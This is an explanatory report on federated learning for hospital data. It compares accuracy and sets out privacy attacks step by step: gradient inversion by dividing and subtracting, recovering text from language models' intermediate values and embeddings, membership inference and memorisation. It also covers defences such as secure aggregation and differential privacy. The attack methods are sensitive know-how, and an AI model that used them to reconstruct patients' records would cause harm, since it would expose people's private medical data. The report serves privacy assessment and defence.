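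The software also affects who can reach the data. A relay outside the firewalls passes messages between the hospitals and the server, so a hospital can join without opening its firewall or involving its IT department. In one of the software's two modes, the hospital's computer directly executes commands that the server sends. Whoever runs the server could then execute commands on a machine that holds patient images, possibly without the hospital's IT staff knowing. The images would stay in the hospital only if no command copied them out.

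Studies with actual patient records allow a better comparison of accuracy. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (2026) predicted deaths and illnesses among people with HIV. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (2025) used surgical records from two Florida centres, in Gainesville and Jacksonville. Both report the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not; random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

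| Prediction | Single-site model | Federated model | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year, people with HIV | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.762 |
| Tuberculosis, people with HIV | 0.831 | 0.844 | 0.848 |
| Long intensive-care stay, tested in Gainesville | 0.79 (trained in Jacksonville) | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Long intensive-care stay, tested in Jacksonville | 0.82 (trained in Gainesville) | 0.87 | 0.89 |

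In these cases, keeping the records apart lowered scores by at most 0.02. Training on only one site's records could lower them far more. The Jacksonville model scored 0.89 on its own patients and 0.79 on Gainesville's.

Federated training does not always come this close to pooled training. *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis* (2026) tested models for detecting from CT scans whether pancreatic cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, and found that pooled training worked best. The paper describes its federated method as recovering much of the pooled model's performance. On the patients from Berlin, however, the pooled model had a balanced accuracy of 0.554 and the federated one 0.418. Random guessing would give 0.5, so neither model would have been much use there.

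Small hospitals have the most to gain from federated training. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Compared with each hospital's own model, federated training raised the AUC of a small neural network by an average of 0.06, but that of a simpler statistical model by only 0.002. The substantial gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. Large hospitals may therefore see little reason to join, even though the small ones need their data. The group's coordinator also has to find errors in the records, although nobody is allowed to view them together.

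### How far this reaches the largest models

The federated models above are thousands of times smaller than current language models. To train the 31-billion-weight Gemma the way phones train Google's keyboard models, each phone would have to send 62 gigabytes per round, as much as all 6,500 phones together send for the smallest keyboard model. Each phone would also need 124 gigabytes of memory to hold every weight and its gradient at two bytes each, ten times the memory of the phones that Artificial Analysis tests.

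Fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model to a particular job, takes far fewer resources. The nodes can keep the original weights fixed and train only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behaviour. Simon found that the main file of Apple's on-device model takes up 4.95 gigabytes and the adapter for a given use about 29 megabytes, so exchanging adapters would involve roughly 160 times less data than exchanging models. Apple does not train these adapters on users' data, but a group of hospitals could each run a large open-weight model on their own servers, train adapters on their own records, and average the adapters. This is probably the most practical way to train a language model on records that cannot leave the building, though it still starts from a model that someone else trained centrally.

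A large model can also be trained from scratch in several distant data centres, using much the same idea as federated averaging. A 20-gigabyte model with 10 billion weights takes 160 seconds to send over a link of one gigabit per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange weights after every step, transfers take up nearly all the time. If they exchange weights every 500 steps, the transfer adds only about 3 percent. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method of this kind called DiLoCo, which matched ordinary training with eight groups of machines while communicating 500 times less. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used the approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents.

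Training across data centres matters more for data localisation rules than training on phones does. A developer could in principle keep European records in a European data centre and American records in an American one, and train a single model on both, sending only model weights across the Atlantic. This would provide only data residency, because the developer would still control both data centres.

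Most of the text used to train the largest models does not have to stay at an edge node. According to AEPD, some language models are trained on hundreds of billions or trillions of words. Apple lists its sources as publicly available information, licensed or purchased data, open-source data, dedicated studies and synthetic data, and says that it does not use its users' private data or interactions. A developer can copy a public web page to any country. Even Gboard depends on public web text. Xu and colleagues first trained each model centrally on web pages, which saved about 1,000 rounds of training on the phones.

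A requirement to train locally would therefore not affect most of a frontier model's early training. It could matter more for private records, such as scans, typed messages and conversations with chatbots. Conversations are the hardest to keep local, because a person who uses a chatbot in the cloud has already sent the raw text to the developer. Keeping that text on the device would mean running the chatbot there too, with the loss of quality that the Gemma scores show. Zhang and colleagues, who helped build one of the largest federated systems, expected that features using generative AI might rely more on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor meant to hide data from the machine's operator.

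## What gradients, embeddings and trained models reveal about the raw data

A hospital that keeps its scans on site still sends out results calculated from them, and the recipient can try to work backwards from the results to the scans. In the toy model of hospital stays, a developer who received a gradient of −8 could calculate how long the patient had stayed, but only if the developer already knew the size of the growth. Training a real model usually involves sending more numbers, which can supply the missing information.

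### How a gradient can contain a record

Most models add a constant, called a *bias*, to their weighted sums, and training adjusts it along with the weights. Suppose the toy model has a bias that starts at 0. For the patient with a 4 cm growth and a 3-day stay, it still estimates 2 days, and the gradient for the weight is still −8. The gradient for the bias is

$$2 \times (2 - 3) = -2$$

The hospital sends both numbers, and the developer can use them to recover the whole record without any prior knowledge of the patient. Dividing the first number by the second gives 4, the size of the growth in centimetres. The developer can then run the model on that size to get the estimate of 2 days. The second number, −2, is twice the error, so the estimate was one day too low and the patient stayed 3 days.

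The same division works in a neural network. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the values in a record by its weights, adds up the products and a bias, and passes the total on if it is positive. Otherwise it outputs zero. (Engineers call this rule ReLU.) A record that leaves the neuron at zero adds nothing to the neuron's gradients. A record $x$ that activates the neuron adds $c \times x$ to the weight gradient and $c$ to the bias gradient, where the sensitivity $c$ is the rate at which the error changes with the neuron's total. If $x$ is the only record that activates the neuron, then

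$$\frac{\text{weight gradient}}{\text{bias gradient}} = \frac{c \times x}{c} = x$$

For a record with values (3, 5) and a sensitivity of 0.2, the weight gradient is (0.6, 1.0) and the bias gradient is 0.2. An attacker can recover (3, 5) by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient, without knowing the sensitivity in advance.

If a second record, (1, 9), activates the same neuron with a sensitivity of 0.1, the contributions add up to a weight gradient of (0.7, 1.9) and a bias gradient of 0.3. Their ratio is about (2.33, 6.33), a blend of two thirds of the first record and one third of the second that matches neither patient's record. If the second sensitivity were −0.1 instead, the ratio would be (5, 1), which does not lie between the two records.

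A blend does not always protect the records in it. Suppose another neuron responds only to the first record, so that division there gives (3, 5). The server has a copy of the model and can calculate what this record added to the shared neuron, which was (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2. It subtracts:

$$(0.7, 1.9) - (0.6, 1.0) = (0.1, 0.9) \qquad 0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$$

Dividing what remains gives (1, 9), the second record. The attack in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) repeats this step until every remaining neuron mixes at least two unknown records. Each subtraction also requires the record's label, the answer the model was supposed to give. The server tries every possible label and keeps the one that reproduces the bias gradient. If no label does, the candidate is a blend and the server discards it. The server therefore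 knows which recovered records are genuine.

### Why two recent studies seem to disagree

*Gradient inversion* reconstructs training records from a gradient or model update. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that a passive server, which follows the training procedure and only inspects what it receives, can recover 94.7 percent of the images in a batch of 128 from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) also assumes a passive server, but concludes that reconstruction is unlikely for modern image models in their usual configurations.

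The researchers tested a different attack, which starts from a random image, calculates the gradient that image would produce, and adjusts the image until its gradient matches the real one. They gave the attacker several advantages, including the correct label and, in most tests, an update based on a single image. Of five modern classifiers at their normal resolution, the attack recovered recognisable shapes and colours from only one, Swin-T, and these were coarse. With two photographs in the update, it recovered only noise from Swin-T. The attack also failed on three object detectors when the node trained them in the normal way.

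| | Searching for a matching image (2025) | Dividing and subtracting (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Image classifiers and object detectors in common use | A two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer |
| First layer | Works on small patches of the image | Takes in the whole image at once, with ReLU |
| Records per update | Usually 1 | 64 to 1,024 |
| Training steps per update | 1 | 1 |
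| Labels | The attacker has them | The attacker works them out |
| Result | Partial recovery from one of five modern classifiers | Exact recovery of most or all of many batches |

The first layer explains much of the difference. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every pixel, so a single division can recover an entire image. Image models usually begin with a convolutional layer, which applies the same few weights to one patch after another. Its gradient sums the contributions from all the patches, so they are mixed together even when the update is based on one photograph. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave networks with convolutional first layers to future work.

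Valadi and colleagues left out attacks based on exact formulas, partly because these typically require the server to tamper with the model. The 2026 result shows that some of these attacks work without tampering on networks with a particular first layer. This is compatible with Valadi and colleagues' finding that search-based attacks mostly fail on modern image models.

### How far each result reaches

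The recovery rate for a passive server depends heavily on the data and on how many records each update combines. These are the percentages that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered on five of their eight datasets:

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 99.7 | 94.7 | 17.5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 100 | 24.7 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.9 | 88.1 | 26.8 |
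| Phone motion-sensor records (HARUS) | 100 | 47.5 | 11.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

Even in a batch of 256, which is large for a small hospital, 11.5 percent is about 29 people. The paper's passive tests all used a network with random weights, which is what a server sends out at the start of training, so they do not show how much a passive server could recover in later rounds.

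The method recovered unusual records first. In one batch of 256 images, it recovered 61 over five passes, and most of them were atypical, such as very dark photographs. An unusual record is more likely to be the only one that activates some neuron. If the same is true of medical records, patients with rare conditions or extreme test results would be at the greatest risk, and they are often the easiest to identify from a few details.

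The reassuring study by Valadi and colleagues also has limits. They tested one target per setting and found that seemingly minor choices could reverse the outcome. For example, the image classifier ResNet-18 resisted or leaked depending on the order of operations inside each block. They warn that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble the configurations they found vulnerable. They also excluded attackers who use a separate model of what the images probably look like, though they cite earlier work where such an attacker reconstructed full-size photographs from a type of model that resisted in their own tests. They suggest that a server might lack this kind of knowledge, but a company that already sells software for reading scans probably has enough scans to build such a model.

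A formula for attacking convolutional networks may soon be available. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, describe how a passive server can use the division at the first fully connected layer, then work backwards through the convolutional layers to the image. They extend the method to larger images and small batches.

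The assumption of a single training step is harder to drop. In federated averaging, each node takes many steps, and the server receives only the total change in the weights. Division still works for a neuron that only one record ever activates, because under the simplest training rule each step adds another multiple of that record. However, a node may go through thousands of records between exchanges, so such neurons will be rarer. The server also can't calculate exactly what to subtract, because it never receives the intermediate weights. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave this case to future work too. Taking many steps still doesn't guarantee that the data is protected, since Valadi and colleagues cite a 2022 study that recovered data from updates accumulated over several local passes.

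A server that tampers with the model can recover much more data than a passive one. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered every phone-sensor record in batches of 512 by changing only the biases, which they chose using one extra batch of similar data. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) attack tables of records without any extra data. The server needs only the range of each value, such as the lowest and highest plausible age. Over several rounds, it chooses weights and biases that cut the batch into thinner and thinner slices, and uses an algebraic test to detect when a slice contains exactly one record. It then recovers that record and the outcome the model was learning to predict.

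The test matters because anyone can see whether a reconstructed photograph makes sense, whereas a false row of blood results looks much like a true one. Diana and colleagues assume that the nodes apply whatever model they receive without checking it. Valadi and colleagues cite research showing that nodes can detect tampering by inspecting the model or its gradients, but hospitals that rely on this would have to carry out the inspection.

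Uncertainty about these attacks has already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. In 2023 the Swedish data-protection authority, IMY, concluded that the providers' local weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the project was not continued. The project's records were tables rather than images, and models for tables often begin with a fully connected layer. The later attacks on such models make IMY's concern look reasonable, although they rely on one-step gradients and IMY was concerned about weights. Valadi and colleagues report that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that each project assesses its specific risks.

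### Intermediate values and embeddings

Attacks on split inference need far fewer special conditions. A device that runs the first layers of a language model and sends the intermediate values to a server is, in practice, sending the text. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) demonstrates this with an attack in which the server starts with a random input, runs it through its own copy of the device's layers, and adjusts the input until the intermediate values match the ones it received. The server then replaces each item in the adjusted input with the nearest real token.

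They tested ten models from two families on questions that patients had asked doctors online, with the first five blocks of layers on the device. The server recovered 99.3 percent of the tokens for the version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, and the lowest figure for any model was 92.1 percent. In a separate test on general questions, the attack on the same Qwen3 model took about seven minutes per prompt on one gaming graphics card.

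Intermediate values leak more reliably than gradients because different inputs are less likely to share them. Many different images can produce nearly the same gradient, so matching the gradient may not guide a search to the original image. Fan and Wang cite a proof that two different texts almost never produce the same intermediate values in a language model. The values therefore contain enough information to determine the text, and the only difficulty is finding it.

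Running more of the model locally protects the data only partly. Fan and Wang had the device discard half of the intermediate values from the smallest Qwen3 model and increased the number of local blocks from two to seven. The share of tokens recovered from patients' questions fell from 99.6 to 75.8 percent, which would still leave most medical questions easy to understand. Strong enough random noise could stop the attack on this model, but it also ruined the server's answers.

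The attacker needs both the intermediate values and the weights of the device's layers. The server's operator normally has both, because it supplied the model. A thief who intercepts only the values would find the attack much harder.

*Embeddings* are a more common output. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A hospital might turn its notes into embeddings on site and store the embeddings in a cloud database that staff can search by meaning. The database would contain no readable text, so the hospital might regard this as data minimisation.

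Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested how much of the text an attacker could get back. They trained one program to guess a text from its embedding and a second to improve the guess. The second program computes the embedding of the current guess, compares it with the target and revises the text, up to five times. The test texts were between 60 and 80 characters long, roughly one sentence, with 800 in each category. These are the percentages that the attack recovered exactly, apart from capital letters and surrounding spaces:

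| Text | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Mistral's mistral-embed | GTR-base, an older open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General prompts | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health-related texts were chatbot prompts rather than clinical notes, so the 47.4 percent does not mean that an attacker could read half of a hospital's notes. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the prompts easier to guess. They did not measure how well the programs would have done without the embedding, or count how many names, numbers or diagnoses were recovered. Those details matter more for privacy than an exact match, because a reconstruction can get one word wrong and still reveal a disease.

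Storing embeddings does not reduce the amount of data either. An OpenAI embedding consists of 1,536 numbers, which take up about 6 kilobytes at four bytes each, nearly 90 times as much as a 70-character sentence.

This attack requires the stored embeddings, the ability to run the same embedding model on other texts, and time to train the two programs. Training took about 62 hours on five graphics cards for OpenAI's model. Anyone can use that model for a fee, so only the embeddings are hard to get. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reviews other methods and finds that all of them require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. A hospital would therefore be safer with an embedding model it kept private than with a commercial or open-weight one. Elaasar and Lopes recommend protecting embeddings according to how sensitive the original text is.

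### Whether a person was in the training data

Even a finished model can reveal information about the people whose records trained it. *Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in the training data. If a clinic trains a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was used learns the neighbour's diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to make smaller errors on records they trained on than on new ones. The attacker must already have the record, or most of it, and be able to run the model on it.

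Small models trained on few records are the most exposed. *Res-MIA* (Zare, 2026) attacked a federated image classifier using only the finished model's outputs and how they depend on fine detail in the image. The attack distinguished training images from new ones with an AUC of up to 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, describes an attack from a contest run by NIST. The contest used soybean genomes in place of human ones, with 125,767 gene variants per record, and four nodes that each trained for 100 passes over their data. The attacker was the server. It could query each node's model, had some extra records, and had the help of one dishonest node. In tests on that node's records, the attack judged membership correctly 90.8 percent of the time. This probably overstates its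 power, because most of the records in the test were likely to be outsiders, and always answering "no" would then also have scored well above half.

Large language models seem to resist such attacks better. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six published attacks on five models from the open Pythia family, the largest with 2.8 billion weights. No attack had an AUC significantly above 0.5. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of new texts, the attacks caught between 0.6 and 2.5 percent of the training texts, close to the 1 percent expected by chance.

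Earlier studies had reported much better results, but some made the test too easy. One widely used test compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from 2023. A simple program that never used the language model could find 94.7 percent of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the newer ones, because the articles had changed. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by pausing the model's training partway through and comparing texts it had already trained on with texts from the same shuffled collection that it had not yet reached.

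Their result does not rule out membership inference on large models. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a stronger attack, which trains many comparison models and checks how unusual the target model's error on a text is. This attack succeeded on models with up to 1 billion weights, though its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The attacker needs enough computing power to train the comparison models and enough similar text to train them on.

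Repetition probably explains much of the contrast between the two groups of models. Wang and colleagues tested Pythia before it had finished its first pass through its training data, so it had trained on most texts about once, and each text was a tiny part of a very large collection. The soybean models made 100 passes through a small collection. A language model that a hospital adapts to a few thousand of its own letters over several passes may resemble the soybean models more than Pythia.

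A high success rate can still leave an attacker unsure about any one person. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people against a model trained on data from 100 of them. The attack correctly flags 50 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,900, which is 99 people. A flagged person would then have about a one-in-three chance of having been in the training data. That is weak proof, but far more than the one-in-a-hundred chance the attacker started with.

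### Records that a model can repeat

Some models disclose training data to an attacker who doesn't already have the record. A language model can *memorise* a passage, meaning it can reproduce it word for word when given the beginning. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues measured this in Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. For 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel, the model had at least an even chance of continuing a 50-token excerpt with exactly the next 50 tokens. An attacker who has the opening of each passage can repeat the measurement, because anyone can use the published weights to compute the probability the model assigns to each token.

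A famous novel is close to the worst case for a model reproducing text from its training data, because copies and quotations of it appear all over the web. A patient's letter may appear only once in one hospital's files, so a model is much less likely to repeat it in full. The risk rises if the same text was copied into many letters, or if the hospital trains the model on the same data many times. Repeating a standard paragraph about hand-washing would do no harm, but repeating a paragraph about one patient that doctors had pasted into every letter for years might.

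Sending a model to someone else can reveal its training records even if the model only predicts a number, such as the length of a hospital stay, and can't reproduce those records in its output. Some simple methods store the records inside the model. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, makes a prediction for a new patient by looking up the most similar old patients, so a hospital that sends one to a developer is also sending its patients' records.

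### Which outputs leak most

Of the outputs here, the intermediate values of a language model leak the most. Fan and Wang's attack recovered nearly all of the text from these values for many models, and the server could carry it out while following the procedure. Embeddings of short texts leak the next most. In either case, keeping the text on the device offers little protection against a recipient who also has the model. It is safer to run the whole model locally or to keep the embeddings under the same restrictions as the text.

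Model updates are harder to rank because their leakage ranges from almost nothing to complete records. A rule that treated all updates as safe would be wrong about a small fully connected network that sends a gradient after every 64 patients, while treating them all as equivalent to raw data would be hard to justify for a large image model that sends its weights after thousands of scans. The person assessing a system needs to know what the first layer is, how many records and training steps each update combines, whether the node checks the model it receives, and whether the server receives each hospital's update separately or only the total. Ren and Zhang (2026) also hold that keeping data local does not ensure privacy. The defense in their paper, *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, alters the gradient before it leaves the node, at some risk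 to the model's accuracy.

A finished model usually reveals less about each person than an update does, but many more people may have access to it. An update normally goes to one server, under a contract that the hospital can enforce. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can attack them for as long as they like, including with methods invented later, and the hospital can't withdraw the weights. A group that trains on sensitive records can reduce this risk by removing duplicate records, making fewer training passes over the data, and offering the model's predictions instead of its weights.

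## Secure aggregation and differential privacy

A server that receives each hospital's model update separately can sometimes reconstruct patients' records from it. Secure aggregation reduces this risk by revealing only the sum of many updates to the server. Differential privacy adds random noise, which also reduces the risk by limiting how much anyone can learn about one person from the result.

### Masks that cancel

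A server that trains a shared model needs only the total of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol designed at Google in which each node masks its numbers so that the masks cancel out when the server adds everything up.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its own number and the other subtracts from its own. A and B agree on 10, A and C on 4, and B and C on 6.

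| Hospital | Own number | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 10 − 4 | 11 |
| B | 7 | − 10 + 6 | 3 |
| C | 9 | + 4 − 6 | 7 |

The server adds 11, 3 and 7 to get 21, which is also the sum of 5, 7 and 9. With masks this small, the server could still learn something about A's number from the 11. Real nodes choose masks at random from a large range and let the results wrap around like the hours on a clock, so every masked value is equally likely, whatever number the node holds.

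A model update contains millions of numbers, and each needs its own mask. Two nodes therefore agree on one short key and use it to generate all the masks. With 1,024 phones and about a million numbers in each phone's update, the protocol sends 1.73 times as much data as unprotected updates would require.

Phones can't contact each other directly, so the server passes on the messages they use to agree on keys. A dishonest server could substitute its own keys at this stage and read everything. Bonawitz and colleagues accept this risk partly because the code for the key exchange is small enough for outsiders to audit. Hospitals can avoid the risk by exchanging keys directly with each other.

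### Dropouts and collusion

If a node loses its connection after agreeing on its masks, the other nodes' numbers still include those masks. For example, if C disconnects at this point, the server receives 11 and 3, which add up to 14 instead of 12 because A has subtracted 4 and B has added 6 to match masks that C never sent.

To allow for this, every node splits its key into pieces beforehand and gives one to each of the others. A large enough group can rebuild the key, but the pieces held by a smaller group reveal nothing about it. A and B give the server their pieces of C's key. The server uses them to work out the masks, 4 and 6, and then calculates 14 + 4 − 6 = 12.

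But C's message may just be late. If the 7 arrives, the server can remove the masks and read C's number, since 7 − 4 + 6 = 9. Each node therefore also adds a private mask. If C's private mask is 20, C sends 27. The other nodes will help the server remove either C's paired masks or its private mask, but never both. If they treat C as missing, the 20 still hides C's number. If they treat C as present, the server can subtract the 20 from the total, but the paired masks still hide C's number.

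A server could try to obtain both by telling some nodes that C had dropped out and others that it had not. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by requiring more nodes to cooperate. With 30 nodes, an honest server needs at least 16. The threshold rises to two thirds, or 20 nodes, if the server might lie about dropouts, and to four fifths, or 24, if it can also read some nodes' memory. Higher thresholds tolerate fewer dropouts. With a threshold of 24, a round fails once seven nodes have dropped out.

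Colluding nodes are harder to deal with. If B and C reveal their numbers to the server, it can subtract them from 21 and learn that A holds 5. No masking scheme can prevent this, because the server needs only the total and the colluders' numbers. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), the masks protect updates as long as the nodes that stay connected outnumber the colluders. With ten nodes and three dropouts, the masks protect against up to six colluders. But if all six are among the seven nodes that remain, they can find the seventh node's update by subtracting their own from the total.

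### When the group is small

Small groups are a particular problem for data localisation rules. Suppose hospitals in several countries train a model together, and a fog node in each country adds up the local updates so that only national subtotals cross the border. If a country has only one participating hospital, its subtotal is that hospital's update, and secure aggregation hides nothing. If it has two, either one can subtract its own update from the subtotal to get the other's. Combining updates from several countries before anyone sees a total would protect the hospitals better, but masked updates would then have to cross borders.

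Comparing two totals can also reveal a node's value. If the total is 21 with all three hospitals and 12 after C leaves, C's number was 9. Subtraction is exact for a stable figure, such as the number of patients with a rare disease. Model updates change from round to round, so subtraction only approximates a node's update, though the approximation may improve over many rounds.

*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes a protocol in which nodes stop if fewer than a set number take part. This prevents the server from requesting a total for a single node, but it doesn't prevent someone from comparing the total for 100 nodes with the total for 99 of them to infer the remaining node's contribution. The minimum also offers little protection if the server's operator controls most of the nodes. Membership is easier to check among hospitals than among phones.

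Even a total from many honest nodes reveals some information about their data. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a keyboard model with a separate weight for each word. A phone's update changes that weight only if its owner typed the word, so an individual update would show the server which words the owner had recently typed. Secure aggregation reveals only that at least one person in the group typed the word. This is harmless for a common word, but an unusual surname or an unannounced product name could be sensitive whoever typed it.

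Adding updates together also makes records harder to reconstruct. If four hospitals each calculate a gradient from 64 records using the same weights, the sum is equivalent to a gradient from 256 records. The passive attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered far fewer photographs from batches of that size. The server would no longer know which hospital a recovered image came from, but a face or name in it might still identify the person.

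### What differential privacy guarantees

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. It compares two situations that are identical except that one person's data are present in the first and absent from the second. If $D$ and $D'$ are the two datasets, $M$ is the randomised calculation and $S$ is any set of possible results, then the guarantee is

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

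and the same must hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how much one person can change the probability of any result. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection and requires more noise.

In membership inference, an observer tries to learn whether a certain patient's record was in the training data. If $\delta$ is zero, seeing the result can multiply the observer's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, even odds of 1 to 1 can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 2.72 / 3.72, or 73 percent.

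| ε | Highest possible certainty, starting from 50% | Highest possible certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may fall well short of them. But at $\varepsilon = 8$ the guarantee on its own rules out very little. If an attack flags half of the people in the training data and only 1 percent of outsiders, being flagged multiplies the odds that a person was in the data by 50. Differential privacy rules out such an attack only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 3.9, the natural logarithm of 50.

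The other number, $\delta$ (delta), allows for a small probability that the limit fails. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset. For example, a hospital that picks one of its 10,000 patients at random and publishes that patient's whole file satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/10{,}000$, even though that patient loses all privacy.

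*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two useful properties of differential privacy. First, engineers can track how privacy losses accumulate. By the simplest calculation, two results from the same records, each with $\varepsilon = 1$, have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 2. Second, later calculations on a protected result can't weaken the guarantee unless they use the original data again. If a hospital publishes the weights of a model trained with differential privacy, the limit on privacy loss therefore also applies to attacks that haven't been invented yet.

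Differential privacy doesn't prevent people from learning general facts and applying them to an individual. If a model trained on thousands of patients' records shows that a 4 cm growth usually means three days in hospital, anyone who knows that a patient has a 4 cm growth can estimate that patient's stay, whether or not the patient's records were in the training data.

### Noise at each node or on the total

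Randomised response, a survey method that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, adds the noise before the data leave the person. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever taken an illegal drug. Each person secretly uses a random device, answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer otherwise. If a share $p$ of them have taken drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is

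$$\tfrac{3}{4}\,p + \tfrac{1}{4}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p$$

If 35 percent say yes, the estimate for $p$ is 20 percent. Someone who said yes has only a 43 percent chance of having taken drugs, so nobody can draw a firm conclusion from one answer. A person who has taken drugs is three times as likely to say yes as one who has not, so $\varepsilon$ is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

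The drawback is a loss of precision. The share of "yes" answers has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and solving for $p$ doubles it to about 3. The true figure could easily be 15 or 25 percent.

Now suppose the people trust the researcher and all answer truthfully. The researcher counts 200 "yes" answers and adds noise to the total before publishing it. One person can change the count by at most 1, so for the same $\varepsilon$ the noise needs a standard deviation of only about 1.3 people, or 0.13 percentage points. Randomised response would need roughly half a million people to be as precise.

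This choice also affects federated learning. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023), whose authors include Apple researchers, contrasts local methods, which require little trust but provably limit accuracy, with central methods, which require a trusted party to hold the data. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) describe a similar choice between adding excessive noise on each device and relying on an honest server.

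Secure aggregation lets each node add much less noise than it would need to protect its update alone, because the server sees only the total. Suppose 100 nodes need noise with a standard deviation of 10 on their total. Each node can add independent noise with a standard deviation of only 1, because independent variances add up. If each node had to protect its own update, it would add noise with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of 100.

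The nodes must add somewhat more noise than this example suggests, because some may drop out and colluding nodes can subtract the noise they added. If half the nodes drop out, the standard deviation of the total noise falls to 7. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes Google's use of the method for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select.

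### Records, people and institutions

An $\varepsilon$ means little unless the reader knows whether it protects a record or a patient. A guarantee for each record limits what anyone can learn about one scan or one letter, but a patient may have ten scans, and removing the patient means removing all ten. By the simplest calculation, $\varepsilon = 1$ for each scan gives only $\varepsilon = 10$ for the patient. For an attacker who starts at even odds on whether the data was included, this raises the maximum certainty from 73 to 99.995 percent.

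Google applies differential privacy at the user level in Gboard, so the guarantee covers everything a phone contributes. Protecting a whole institution is much harder, because hiding whether a particular hospital took part would require noise comparable to that hospital's entire influence on the model. In a group of three hospitals, that much noise would obscure most of what the model could learn.

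Hospitals can instead protect records or patients within each institution. In *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026), each institution adapts a language model with differential privacy on its own data and shares the model's answers to public questions. The privacy guarantee extends to these answers because they are computed from the protected model. Since the hospital already holds its patients' records, it can add noise to their total, which requires less noise than protecting each record separately. However, the guarantee covers only single records at one institution, so the privacy losses add up for a patient who has attended two hospitals.

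### How private training works in practice

In private training, the node limits how much each record or person can change the model, then adds noise. Suppose three patients' gradients are −8, −2 and 3, and the limit is 4. The node clips the −8 to −4, sums the gradients to get −3, and adds random noise in proportion to the limit. Patients with the largest gradients lose the most influence. They are often unusual, so private training tends to protect the people at greatest risk by learning less from them.

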